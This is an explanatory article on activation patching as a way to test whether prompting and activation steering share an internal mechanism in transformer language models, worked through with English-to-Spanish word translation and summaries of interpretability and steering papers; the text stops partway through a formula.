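# Patching activations between prompted and steered runs to test for a shared mechanism

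## Prompts, steering vectors and activation patching

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. A researcher runs the network twice under different conditions, copies some of the numbers it computed in one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers can use patching to compare prompting and steering, two ways of controlling a language model. Prompting puts instructions or examples in the model's input text. Steering leaves the text unchanged and adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. Both can produce the same output, and patching can test whether they do so through the same internal computation.

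Translating single words from English to Spanish is a convenient test case. For the input "dog", the wanted output is "perro", which is only a token or two long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). When a translation splits into several tokens, *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) scores only the first, and the same convention will do for "perro". The prompt "dog →" alone gives a model little indication that the answer should be in Spanish. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how much examples matter on six simple tasks, including English-to-French translation. Of the queries that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly after ten examples, it got 5.5% right when given only the query word.

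### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at each position rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream carries each layer's results to later layers but does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

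Two kinds of component add to it. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the update at one position in layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of that layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward network), and a_ℓj is the output of the layer's j-th attention head. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 448 heads.

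An MLP layer works on each position separately. It can transform what the stream holds at "dog", but it has no access to what the stream holds at any other word. Attention heads do the moving between positions. A head multiplies the vector x_j at every available position by a matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by a second matrix W_O, and adds the product to the stream at the current position i:

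output at i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · (W_V · x_j)

The weights A_ij are the head's attention pattern. They determine which positions the head reads from, while W_V and W_O determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so the same pattern could carry quite different content. In the models discussed here, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A simple behavior score for the translation task is the logit of "perro" minus the logit of an alternative such as "cat".

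### How a prompt acts

A prompted run might use the text "house → casa, book → libro, dog →". The model's weights and the embedding of "dog" are the same as in a run without the examples. The only difference is that the model now has earlier positions to attend to. MLP layers work on one position at a time, so the example pairs can affect the computation at the final arrow only through attention heads. The same is true of an instruction such as "Translate into Spanish:".

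For this reason, Todd and colleagues searched only attention heads for components that carry the task. The ten heads in GPT-J with the strongest effect were mostly in the early-middle layers, and at the final token they attended mainly to the output words of the examples. In the Spanish prompt, these would be "casa" and "libro".

### How a steering vector acts

A steered run uses the plain input, "dog →". At a chosen layer and at chosen positions, the researcher changes the residual stream:

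h ← h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the steering, and the number α sets its strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a positive α as moving the model toward the behavior and a negative α as moving it away. The layers before the chosen one compute exactly what they did in the baseline run, and the layers after it process the altered stream as usual. The researcher adds the vector directly at the final position, so no attention head has to carry it there.

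Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a given layer, and added the scaled difference to the activations in a new run. The steered model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

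A vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy, so researchers usually use the difference-in-means method. To build a vector for Spanish translation, a researcher would record the residual stream at one layer and position for many prompts with Spanish examples and many comparable prompts without them. The vector v is the average over the first set minus the average over the second.

The experimenter must still choose the layer, the positions and α, and the results depend heavily on these choices. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers and five strengths for each behavior, 110 combinations in all, on multiple-choice questions. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the best setting raised the share of answers showing a preference for quick rewards from 24% to 98%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting for sycophancy raised the share of sycophantic answers only from 86% to 88%. Todd and colleagues add the vector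 at the final token, whereas Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, add theirs at every token of the prompt and the answer. Laiyk and colleagues also scale the added vector by the length of h, because residual vectors grow longer with depth and a vector of fixed length would be relatively smaller in late layers.

Steering can also produce word translations. Laiyk and colleagues built function vectors from the outputs of selected heads, using English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs, and added them to bare English words in three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The correct translation rose in the ranking of next tokens, but so did translations into other languages, including ones absent from the examples. For "password" in Gemma-2-2B, the Italian "parola" gained the most, at 11 percentage points, while the Spanish "contraseña"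 gained about 3. So even if a steered run ranks "perro" first, the candidates just below it may be quite different from those in a prompted run. This suggests that agreement on one word is weak evidence about the computation behind it.

### Copying activations from one run to another

There are now three runs to compare.

| Run | Text | Vector added | Wanted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | dog → | none | anything but "perro" |
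| Prompted | house → casa, book → libro, dog → | none | "perro" |
| Steered | dog → | αv at one layer | "perro" |

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model, the donor, into another, the recipient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call these runs the source and destination. In the procedure they describe, the experimenter runs the model on the donor input and saves its activations, then runs it on the recipient input and overwrites the activations at a chosen place with the saved ones. The experimenter lets the run finish, checks how the output has changed, and repeats this for every place of interest. The place can be the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one MLP layer or one head, or even a single neuron.

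The donor can be an average over many runs. Todd and colleagues replace a head's output with its mean over many intact example prompts. The recipient prompt has the same format, but they shuffle its answers, so that "house" might appear next to "libro" and the examples no longer demonstrate a task.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) patched activations between two prompted runs of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model. The donor prompt used example pairs to set up a translation of "book" from German into Italian, and the recipient prompt set up a translation of "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the donor run to the recipient run, one layer at a time. Patches in layers 0 to 11 changed little, and the model still produced the Chinese word for lemon. Patches in layers 12 to 16 produced "limone", the Italian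 word for lemon, which combines the recipient's concept with the donor's language. From about layer 16 on, the output was "libro", the Italian word for book and the donor's own answer. The model evidently determined the output language at the last position several layers before it determined the concept, which the output of an ordinary run would not show.

The components a patch can find depend on how the two runs differ. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between sentences about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, where the model has to name the country each has led. The patches will locate components that respond to the person but miss those that work identically in both runs, such as any that make the answer a country. Similarly, comparing the prompted run with the baseline run will pick out the parts that process "translate into Spanish" but mostly miss the parts that recognize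 a dog, because the word "dog" appears in both runs.

### Denoising and noising

Patching can go in either direction. Denoising puts activations from a run that has the behavior into one that lacks it, for instance from the prompted run into the baseline run. If "perro" appears, the patched activations were sufficient to produce the behavior in that setting. Noising puts baseline activations into the prompted run. If "perro" disappears, the activations they replaced were necessary in that setting.

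Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating denoising and noising as two views of one measurement, using a pair of toy circuits that carry over easily to translation. Suppose one head brings "translate this word" to the final position, another brings "into Spanish", and a later MLP layer promotes "perro" only if both have arrived. Denoising either head alone does not restore "perro", because the other half of the instruction is still missing, but noising either head removes it. Now suppose instead that two heads both bring "into Spanish" and either is sufficient. Denoising either head restores the Spanish, but noising either one has no effect because the other still supplies the instruction. A researcher who ran only one type of patching would miss both heads in one of these two cases.

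The division of labor in the toy example is plausible. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) also patched between two prompted runs, one with intact examples of whole-sentence translation and one with corrupted examples. One kind of corruption mixed up the target languages, and the other replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. In Gemma-3-12B, the heads that mattered for the language were mostly different from those that mattered for the meaning. The top 5% of each group had a Jaccard index of 0.13, where 0 means no shared heads and 1 means identical sets.

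### Total and indirect effects

The terms for measuring this come from causal mediation analysis, a method for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it. The indirect effect, the part that runs through aspirin, is how much recovery changes when patients go without the drug but each gets as much aspirin as they would have taken on it.

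Mediated effects are nearly impossible to measure directly in a clinic, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models and pointed out that a researcher can rerun the same sentence under any intervention. They used it to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect, measured as the proportional change in the ratio, was 92.6. They then tested single neurons and attention heads as mediators. On a related set of pronoun sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

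For the translation task, write S for the behavior score and M for some component. With differences in place of ratios, the definitions are

total effect = S(prompted) − S(baseline)

indirect effect of M = S(baseline, with M copied from prompted) − S(baseline)

Suppose the score is −4 in the baseline run and +3 in the prompted run, so the total effect is 7. If copying one head's output from the prompted run into the baseline run raises the score to −1, that head's indirect effect is 3, or about 43% of the total. The second formula is denoising. Noising measures S(prompted) − S(prompted, with M copied from baseline), and the two results can differ, as the toy circuits show. The indirect effects of all components also need not sum to the total effect. Pearl derives the simple sum of direct and indirect effects for linear models, but a transformer is not linear, and one component's effect can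 depend on the state of the others (an interaction effect).

The same formulas hold with "steered" in place of "prompted". Cheng and colleagues used a steered run as the donor and an unsteered run as the recipient to study how a steering vector makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Both runs use the same text, so every position has an exact counterpart, and their activations are identical before the steering layer.

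A prompt and a steering vector can have similar total effects. Lasnier and colleagues added steering vectors at roughly 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads in Gemma-3-12B, and without any instruction the model translated about as well as it did with an explicit one. This result compares only outputs, and no published study appears to have patched directly between a prompted run and a steered run that matched it in behavior. Such patching could test whether the network computes "perro" in the same way in both runs from some layer on. The runs must differ at first, because heads in the prompted run gather information from "casa" and "libro" over many layers, while a vector added at layer 10 does not depend on the heads in layers 1 to 9. After that, the later heads and MLP layers might process both states alike, or they might produce the Spanish word through different components.

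## What it means for two routes to share a mechanism

The claim that a prompt and a steering vector work the same way could mean at least four things. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to establish, using the translation of "dog" as the example.

| Claim | Meaning for "perro" | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | Both runs give "perro" the same behavior score | A clear difference in the scores |
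| Same components | The heads and MLP layers that matter in the prompted run also matter in the steered run | A head that one run needs for its Spanish and the other does not |
| Interchangeable activations | A component's activation from either run can replace its counterpart in the other without changing the score | A swap that changes the score in either direction |
| Same later use | After the swapped activation, the same later components turn it into "perro" in the same way | A later component that "perro" depends on in one run but not in the other |

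Two runs can use the same components without having interchangeable activations, because a head that writes "Spanish" in one run may write "some Romance language" in the other. Cheng and colleagues distinguished these claims when comparing steering methods. They made refusal vectors by three methods and found a circuit for each, meaning a subset of the model's connections that suffices for most of the effect. The circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Overlap alone does not show that one circuit can replace another, so they also steered with one vector while leaving active only the circuit found with a different vector. This preserved most of the effect, whereas random circuits twice the size preserved less than 10%. Because the test exchanged sets of connections and not the activations that pass through them, it is strong evidence that the vectors use the same components, but it doesn't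 establish that their activations are interchangeable.

Two runs can also have interchangeable activations at one layer but process them differently in later layers. Suppose that after layer 20 the prompted run's residual stream represents "dog" and "Spanish" separately, and a later MLP layer combines them into "perro". Suppose the steered run's residual stream already contains the direction for "perro", which needs no further processing. Copying either state into the other run leaves the score unchanged, so the researcher can detect the difference only by also intervening on the later MLP layer.

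### Why the two runs must converge somewhere

The prompted and steered runs both end with the same output matrix and softmax. Copying the last layer's residual stream at the final position from the steered run into the prompted run therefore gives exactly the steered run's output. If the two runs already matched in behavior, the swap doesn't change the behavior. This would be true even if the runs had no other step in common, so a successful swap at the last layer is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

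In the steered run, nothing before the steering layer can carry the behavior, so if the two routes merge, they must merge between that layer and the output. The merge point is the earliest depth from which their activations, at specified positions and components, can replace each other with the same effect. In a 28-layer model steered at layer 10, a merge point at layer 12 would mean that the routes share most of the remaining computation, while one at layer 27 would mean that they share little more than an output matrix.

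The extent of the merging matters as well as the depth. Ignoring the normalization before the output matrix, the behavior score is

S = (u_perro − u_cat) · h_final

where each u is the row of the output matrix for that token. Two runs have equal scores whenever their final vectors agree along this one direction. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so a matching score leaves 4,095 of them unconstrained. Matching the probabilities of many tokens would constrain far more.

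### The case for a common mechanism

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that both routes change the probability a model assigns to a latent concept, a hidden variable such as "the speaker is a narcissist" that affects many answers at once. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of a concept are its prior log odds plus the log of a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors the concept. In their account, examples in the prompt are evidence. A steering vector changes the prior, adding the same amount to the log odds whatever the text contains. Together these give

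log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

In this equation, c is the concept, c′ is its absence, x is the prompt and N is the number of examples in it. The steering strength is m, called α in the earlier steering formula. Here α is an exponent that makes each further example count for less than the one before. The constant b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, while a and γ set how much each route contributes. The term a·m rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If a linear classifier can recover the log odds from the hidden vector, moving the vector along the concept's direction changes the log odds in proportion to the distance moved.

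Probability is an S-shaped function of log odds, so the model predicts sharp transitions. Behavior should change slowly at first, then quickly around the point where the log odds cross zero, which happens at

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With made-up values of a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the unsteered model reaches a probability of 50% at 16 examples. Steering at m = 1 lowers this to 4 examples, and steering at m = −1 raises it to 36. At 16 examples, those two settings give probabilities of 88% and 12%, so a modest change in steering reverses the typical answer.

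The equation fits real models very well. Bigelow and colleagues combined prompts and steering in the same runs, using yes-or-no questions about five personas and up to 128 examples. For each model and persona, they fitted the equation's four constants to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. Predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with Llama-3.1-8B's behavior at r = 0.98. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The equation fails at large steering strengths, where the answers drift toward 50–50 even after many examples.

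None of this identifies the circuit. For a yes-or-no question, the log odds of the two answers are the difference between their logits, and many components contribute to each logit. If the examples and the vector both shift one internal "narcissist" variable, which later layers convert into an answer, their effects would add in log odds. Their effects would also add, and the same four constants would fit, if the examples worked through one set of heads and the vector through a separate set of MLP layers, with each set promoting the narcissist's answer independently. The design excludes a vector that merely promotes "Yes", because "No" is the persona's answer to half of the questions, but it doesn't exclude two separate circuits that both compute the persona's answer. Patching could distinguish a shared variable from separate circuits, because if the circuits were separate, a researcher could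 disable the heads without weakening the vector's effect.

Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models implement these updates, and one of their side experiments doesn't fit well with the simplest version of a shared variable. They computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. The similarity between these vectors and one computed without examples dropped suddenly after a single example. The new vectors also had a weaker effect when rescaled to equal length. If examples only moved the state along a fixed concept direction, all these vectors should point the same way. Bigelow and colleagues don't explain the difference.

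*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument, based on a theorem about a single transformer block (an attention layer and the MLP layer after it). Deleting an instruction from the prompt leaves the block's output unchanged if one adds a vector and makes a rank-one change to the MLP weights. The vector is the attention output with the instruction minus the attention output without it. Both corrections differ from token to token, so no fixed vector is exactly equivalent to the instruction. The best single substitute, in the least-squares sense, is the average of the token-specific vectors, which is close to what difference-in-means computes.

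How much the averaging loses depends on the task. Mazzawi and colleagues put fixed vectors and fixed weight changes into every layer of Gemma 3 1B and removed the instruction. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.0% on Spanish-to-English word translation, and from 79.0% to 47.6% on naming the capitals of countries. These experiments compared outputs and also changed the weights, so they provide little evidence about whether a vector alone would bring the later layers into the same state as the instruction does.

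### When a steered token can stand in for a prompt token

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a more direct correspondence for one attention head. In their setting, prompting appends a token p after the last input token t. Steering appends nothing and adds a vector r to the representation of t. When the head averages the tokens' values, W_V x, at a later reading position, each token's weight before normalization is

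a = exp(q · k / √d)

where q = W_Q h is the query computed from the reading position's vector h, k = W_K x is the token's key, and d is the length of the key. The theorem guarantees an r that makes the steered output equal the prompted output if some direction z satisfies

W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h) · (W_K z) ≠ 0

Moving t along z changes how much attention it receives without changing what the head copies from it.

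The proof constructs r in two steps. Suppose t and p have weights of 3 and 1. Together they contribute three quarters of t's value plus one quarter of p's, with a total weight of 4. Moving t a quarter of the way toward p gives it this combined value. Adding a suitable multiple of z then brings its weight to 4 without changing that value. The steered token now contributes exactly what the pair did, and the rest of the average is unchanged.

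This r fits one reading position. It also works exactly for another position h′ if the change in the query, W_Q(h′ − h), is orthogonal to both W_K(x_p − x_t) and W_K r. Otherwise, the error is at most

D · (2‖W_K(x_p − x_t)‖ + ‖W_K r‖) · ρ / (4√d)

Here D is the largest distance between any two of the values involved, and ρ is the distance from the new query to the set of queries for which the match is exact. The error also never exceeds D. A similar theorem covers longer prompts and several steered tokens. However, extra tokens can add directions to which the change in the query must be orthogonal, so the match tends to become more fragile.

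The theorem covers only one head in one layer, with the context and query fixed and without normalization or position encoding. In a full model, a change in one layer alters the queries and contexts in the next. All the heads in a layer also receive the same r, and Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head example in which each head has its own solution but no single r matches both outputs. Their measurements in OLMo 3 7B, which uses normalization and position encoding, still follow the predicted pattern. After they fitted a vector to the prompted attention output, the error was very small at the original query and grew with distance from the matching set. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens.

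The theorem proves that a suitable vector exists for a given prompt, context and reading position. Difference-in-means steering uses one fixed vector for every input, with no guarantee that it is close to a suitable one. In OLMo, Zhu and Zhu found that difference-in-means vectors for safety pointed partly in the same direction as the constructed ones. That makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but they do not claim that the two routes are equivalent across a whole forward pass or during free generation.

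### Reasons to expect separate routes

The most obvious reason for doubt is that a prompt has to enter through attention and a vector does not. Within one layer, adding prompt tokens changes a head's output to

(1 − λ) · (output from the original text) + λ · (output from the prompt tokens)

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prompt. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a gate, because every weight on the original text shrinks by the same factor, 1 − λ. The result concerns trained prefixes, which are learned vectors placed before the text, but the softmax arithmetic is the same for ordinary prompt tokens. The value of λ depends on the query. As *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) puts it, a prefix rescales the original attention output and adds a bias that depends on the query. A constant steering vector has no such dependence at the point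 where it enters.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared prompting with steering by measuring this difference. They generated responses with a prompt, ran the same responses through the model without it, and subtracted the activations at each token. Any prompt can be written this way as a form of steering, but it reduces to a constant vector only if the differences all have the same direction and size. The sizes clearly differ. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained steering methods that compute a separate strength for each token from its activations, and these outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. The objection is strongest for long responses. A test that scores only "perro" involves one position, where a researcher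 can tune the strength to match, although the right strength may still vary from word to word.

Steering vectors also seem to make little use of the attention patterns that a prompt depends on. Cheng and colleagues steered refusal while holding every attention score at its unsteered value, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across three model families, so the vector acted mainly on what the heads copied. Holding a prompted run to the baseline attention pattern would disrupt it far more, because the baseline run gives the added tokens no attention.

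This seems to conflict with Zhu and Zhu's construction, which usually has to change a token's attention weight. Part of the conflict may come from where the vector is added. Cheng and colleagues add it at every position. Leaving aside normalization and position encoding, this raises the key side of every attention score by the same amount for a given query, and the softmax cancels a uniform increase. That cancellation doesn't happen when only one token is steered. In any case, the result concerns how a vector's effect spreads from the steering layer. A prompted state could behave similarly once the heads have gathered the instruction, so prompting and steering could still share a later path even though they enter the model differently.

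Another difficulty is that many different vectors produce the same behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call steering vectors non-identifiable because the behavior does not determine the vector. For small steering strengths,

logits(steered) ≈ logits(baseline) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the steered activations. If some direction v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect in this approximation, and so do infinitely many other vectors. Such a direction exists only if the rank of J is lower than the dimension of the residual stream. For a single behavior score on a single input, the conclusion needs no assumption about rank. To first order, the score depends only on the component of v along its gradient, and every direction orthogonal to that gradient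 is free.

Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering vectors with one another in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using classifiers to score five traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random orthogonal direction to a vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider negligible. They also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations.

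The experiments are weaker than the theory suggests. The random directions had length one, so they would be a small disturbance if the original vector was much longer. Adding an orthogonal direction as long as the vector itself moved the logits a great deal. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering shifted the logits by a distance of 113, and adding the orthogonal direction shifted them by another 118. A classifier rated the traits as similar, but the full output distributions did not match. The paper also uses how activations usually vary to estimate which directions don't affect the later layers, and it acknowledges that this is not the same as measuring them.

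If two different vectors give the same behavior, the behavior can't show which internal state a prompt produces. This non-identifiability also means that a large angle between the steering vector and the shift caused by a prompt doesn't show that the mechanisms differ, because most of the difference may have little effect on later layers. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 but still worked through each other's circuits. Requiring identical states would also be too strict, since *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. It is more useful to compare how the two states affect the rest of the network, which a researcher can measure by swapping them.

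## Preparing prompted and steered runs that behave alike

The result of swapping activations between a prompted run and a steered run is easy to misread if the two runs behave differently. If one run strongly favors "perro" and the other barely does, their activations will probably differ in size even if both runs use the same mechanism. So the researcher has to match the runs' behavior before patching.

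### The wording of the prompt

An instruction and a set of examples can produce the same translation even though the attention heads have different text to attend to. "Translate into Spanish: dog →" contains no Spanish example words such as "casa" or "libro", so a finding about example prompts may not hold for instructions. In either case, the simplest design puts the added text before the plain input and changes nothing else, so the prompted run ends with the same words as the baseline run.

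It also helps to write several versions of the prompt. In experiments on personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte used five interchangeable instructions for each trait and measured how far apart the resulting activations were. That distance is a useful baseline, because there is no reason to expect a steered run to resemble a prompted run more closely than two paraphrases resemble each other.

### Where the vector comes from

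The source text, on which the researcher records the activations for the vector, matters a great deal. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the steering procedure the same and changed only the source text and the token position at which they recorded the activations. They compared steered runs with one another, using three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 20 target behaviors included mentioning cats, answering with many emoji, refusing requests and talking nonsense. A response counted as a success if a judge model found that it showed the behavior and was still readable.

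| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behavior | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt plus an answer showing it | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source is the model's state at the last token of the prompt, when it is about to produce the behavior but the text contains no example of it. This source scored more than twice as high as an average over finished answers. Both scores are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve. The last token still scored higher than the average when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

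The same pattern held in 16 tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word. Vectors recorded just before the answer worked far better than vectors recorded from text that included it. The latter do sometimes work, and their success depends partly on the "about to produce it" direction. Removing the part of each vector that pointed along that direction lowered success by 8 to 22 percentage points.

Their most effective method, tail subtraction, takes the last-token state of the full prompt and subtracts the state for the same final question without the instruction or examples. With simple averaging, this raised success in Gemma-2-9B-IT from 28.8% with no subtraction to 86.3%. Subtracting ordinary negative examples raised it to 60.1%.

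Unfortunately, the most effective vector is also the most circular one for a patching experiment. In the translation task, tail subtraction amounts to

v = average of (h_prompted − h_baseline) at the final arrow

If the researcher computes v from "dog" alone and adds it to the baseline run for "dog" with α = 1, the result is

h_baseline + (h_prompted − h_baseline) = h_prompted

The steered state is now an exact copy of the prompted state, so swapping the two at that layer and position changes nothing. The swap would succeed in any network because the result follows from the arithmetic. Averaging over many words makes the match approximate, but v still points in the direction of the prompt's average effect, so the swap tests only whether the differences between words matter.

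One remedy is to build the vector from different material. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared vectors from seven types of prompt on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, using Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 for vectors built from the same questions with different prompts. A vector from the low end of that range would be a much better test than one taken from the prompt under study, although it would still come from the same questions.

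To make the Spanish vector more independent of the prompt, a researcher could build it from ordinary Spanish text with no translation prompt. But this resembles the answer-only sources, which were the weakest in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, so the vector may be too weak to match the prompt. The researcher could instead train the vector to make the target answers more likely, without using the prompted run's activations in the training objective.

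### Layer and positions

The prompted and steered runs can share a mechanism only after the steering layer, so steering at a late layer leaves few layers to test. Steering at a very early layer is also a problem, because the prompt keeps adding information over many layers and a vector added once must replace all of it.

Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements suggest a reasonable compromise for the steering layer. They measured separately what a prompt adds at each layer and its total effect up to that layer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the best steering layer from earlier work was either the last layer where the prompt added a lot or the one right after it. The total effect began to level off around the same depth. Because the prompt adds less after this point, steering there has to compensate for less of its later effect.

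No single layer suits every behavior. Heyman and Vandeputte studied format and language instructions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the chosen layers ranged from 9 to 39. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors in up to 36 models and also found that the best layer varied widely by model and task. It is safer to pick the layer on one set of words and run the patching on another.

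The next choice is which tokens to steer. To produce "perro", steering only at the final arrow is enough in principle, but it leaves the state at "dog" unchanged from the baseline run. The prompted run may have changed that state, so the two runs could be interchangeable at the arrow but not at "dog".

Steering one token may also work for longer responses. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, and found that this often kept much of the control that came from steering every token. One position needs a larger coefficient than many. If a later attention head reads from several steered tokens, each with strength λ, the strength that best reproduces their effect at a single token j is

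β = λ · (attention weight on all steered tokens) / (attention weight on token j)

With five equally weighted tokens, β is 5λ. The formula is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, and it matches only one head's output at one reading position. That coefficient may not produce the same behavior over a whole response.

### Lining up the tokens

The prompted run has more tokens than the steered run, so the tenth position in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. The researcher has to match positions by counting from the end.

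| Run | Extra text | Second-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | house → casa, book → libro, | dog | → |
| Steered | none | dog | → |

Only the shared suffix, "dog →", can be compared position by position. Many tokenizers treat "dog" at the start of a text and " dog" after a space as different tokens, so the researcher should check that the token IDs match, not just the words. The suffix also comes later in the prompted run, so a second baseline with shuffled examples before "dog →" helps separate the effect of the demonstrated task from the effect of having more text.

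In longer responses, once the two runs produce different words, their activations differ partly because the models are processing different text. Response lengths can also diverge. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper on steering for honesty and compassion, Qwen3.6-27B averaged several hundred tokens per response in the aligned baseline condition for compassion, while its steered responses were far shorter. The paper therefore compares activations over the first 50 tokens.

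Continuations of equal length can still contain different words. A cleaner solution is teacher forcing, which feeds both runs the same fixed continuation instead of letting each generate its own. Heyman and Vandeputte do this when they compare the same responses with and without the prompt, so every response token has an exact counterpart.

Teacher forcing favors whichever route produced the text. A response from the prompted run may contain phrases that the steered model would never generate. The forced text can also bring out the behavior by itself. After three flattering sentences, even the baseline model may assign a high probability to a fourth. The contrast between the runs could then shrink for reasons unrelated to the vector. It is worth repeating the comparison with a continuation from the steered run, and giving most weight to the early tokens.

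### Prompting as an intervention on each token

With the tokens aligned, Heyman and Vandeputte write the prompt's effect on response token i at a given layer as Δ_i:

h_i(prompted) = h_i(plain) + Δ_i

The length of Δ_i is large at some tokens and near zero at others. In the sycophancy responses, the prompt had the strongest effect at sentence markers and at points where the response could turn more or less sycophantic. The effect also varied by depth, with layers that added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question alternating with layers where the prompt had a broader effect.

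Heyman and Vandeputte's token-specific steering methods, which they call Prompt Steering Replacement models, use the update

h_i ← h_i + α · max(0, w · h_i + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned values that set the strength at each token from that token's activations. Taking the maximum with zero lets the method leave a token unsteered. Some versions were trained to reproduce the prompted activations at the steered layer and all later ones, and others only to make the prompted response more likely. One type steers a single layer and another steers every layer. For the personality traits, the training data contained only coherent responses in which the prompt had produced the trait.

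To compare the methods fairly, each method's strength was adjusted until its responses were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table shows how strongly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses then expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Average trait score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 95.7 |
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 30.2 |
| Replacement model, one layer | 74.7 |
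| Replacement model, all layers | 96.4 |

The ordinary vector is far from matching the prompt. The all-layer replacement matches it very well, but is awkward for patching because it steers at every layer. After a researcher patches layer 15, the method intervenes again at layer 16, so no later part of the network processes the patched state undisturbed. A single-layer vector gives a cleaner experiment, though it is harder to match to the prompt.

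The approach also has limits with more complex requests. Gemma-2-9B-IT followed 85.7% of response-format instructions when they were in the prompt, but 71.9% with the best replacement model. Heyman and Vandeputte say the work covers single instructions, not full system prompts.

Their most relevant result for patching is a layer-by-layer comparison of prompted and steered activations. They measured

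relative error = ‖Δ(prompted) − Δ(steered)‖ / ‖Δ(prompted)‖

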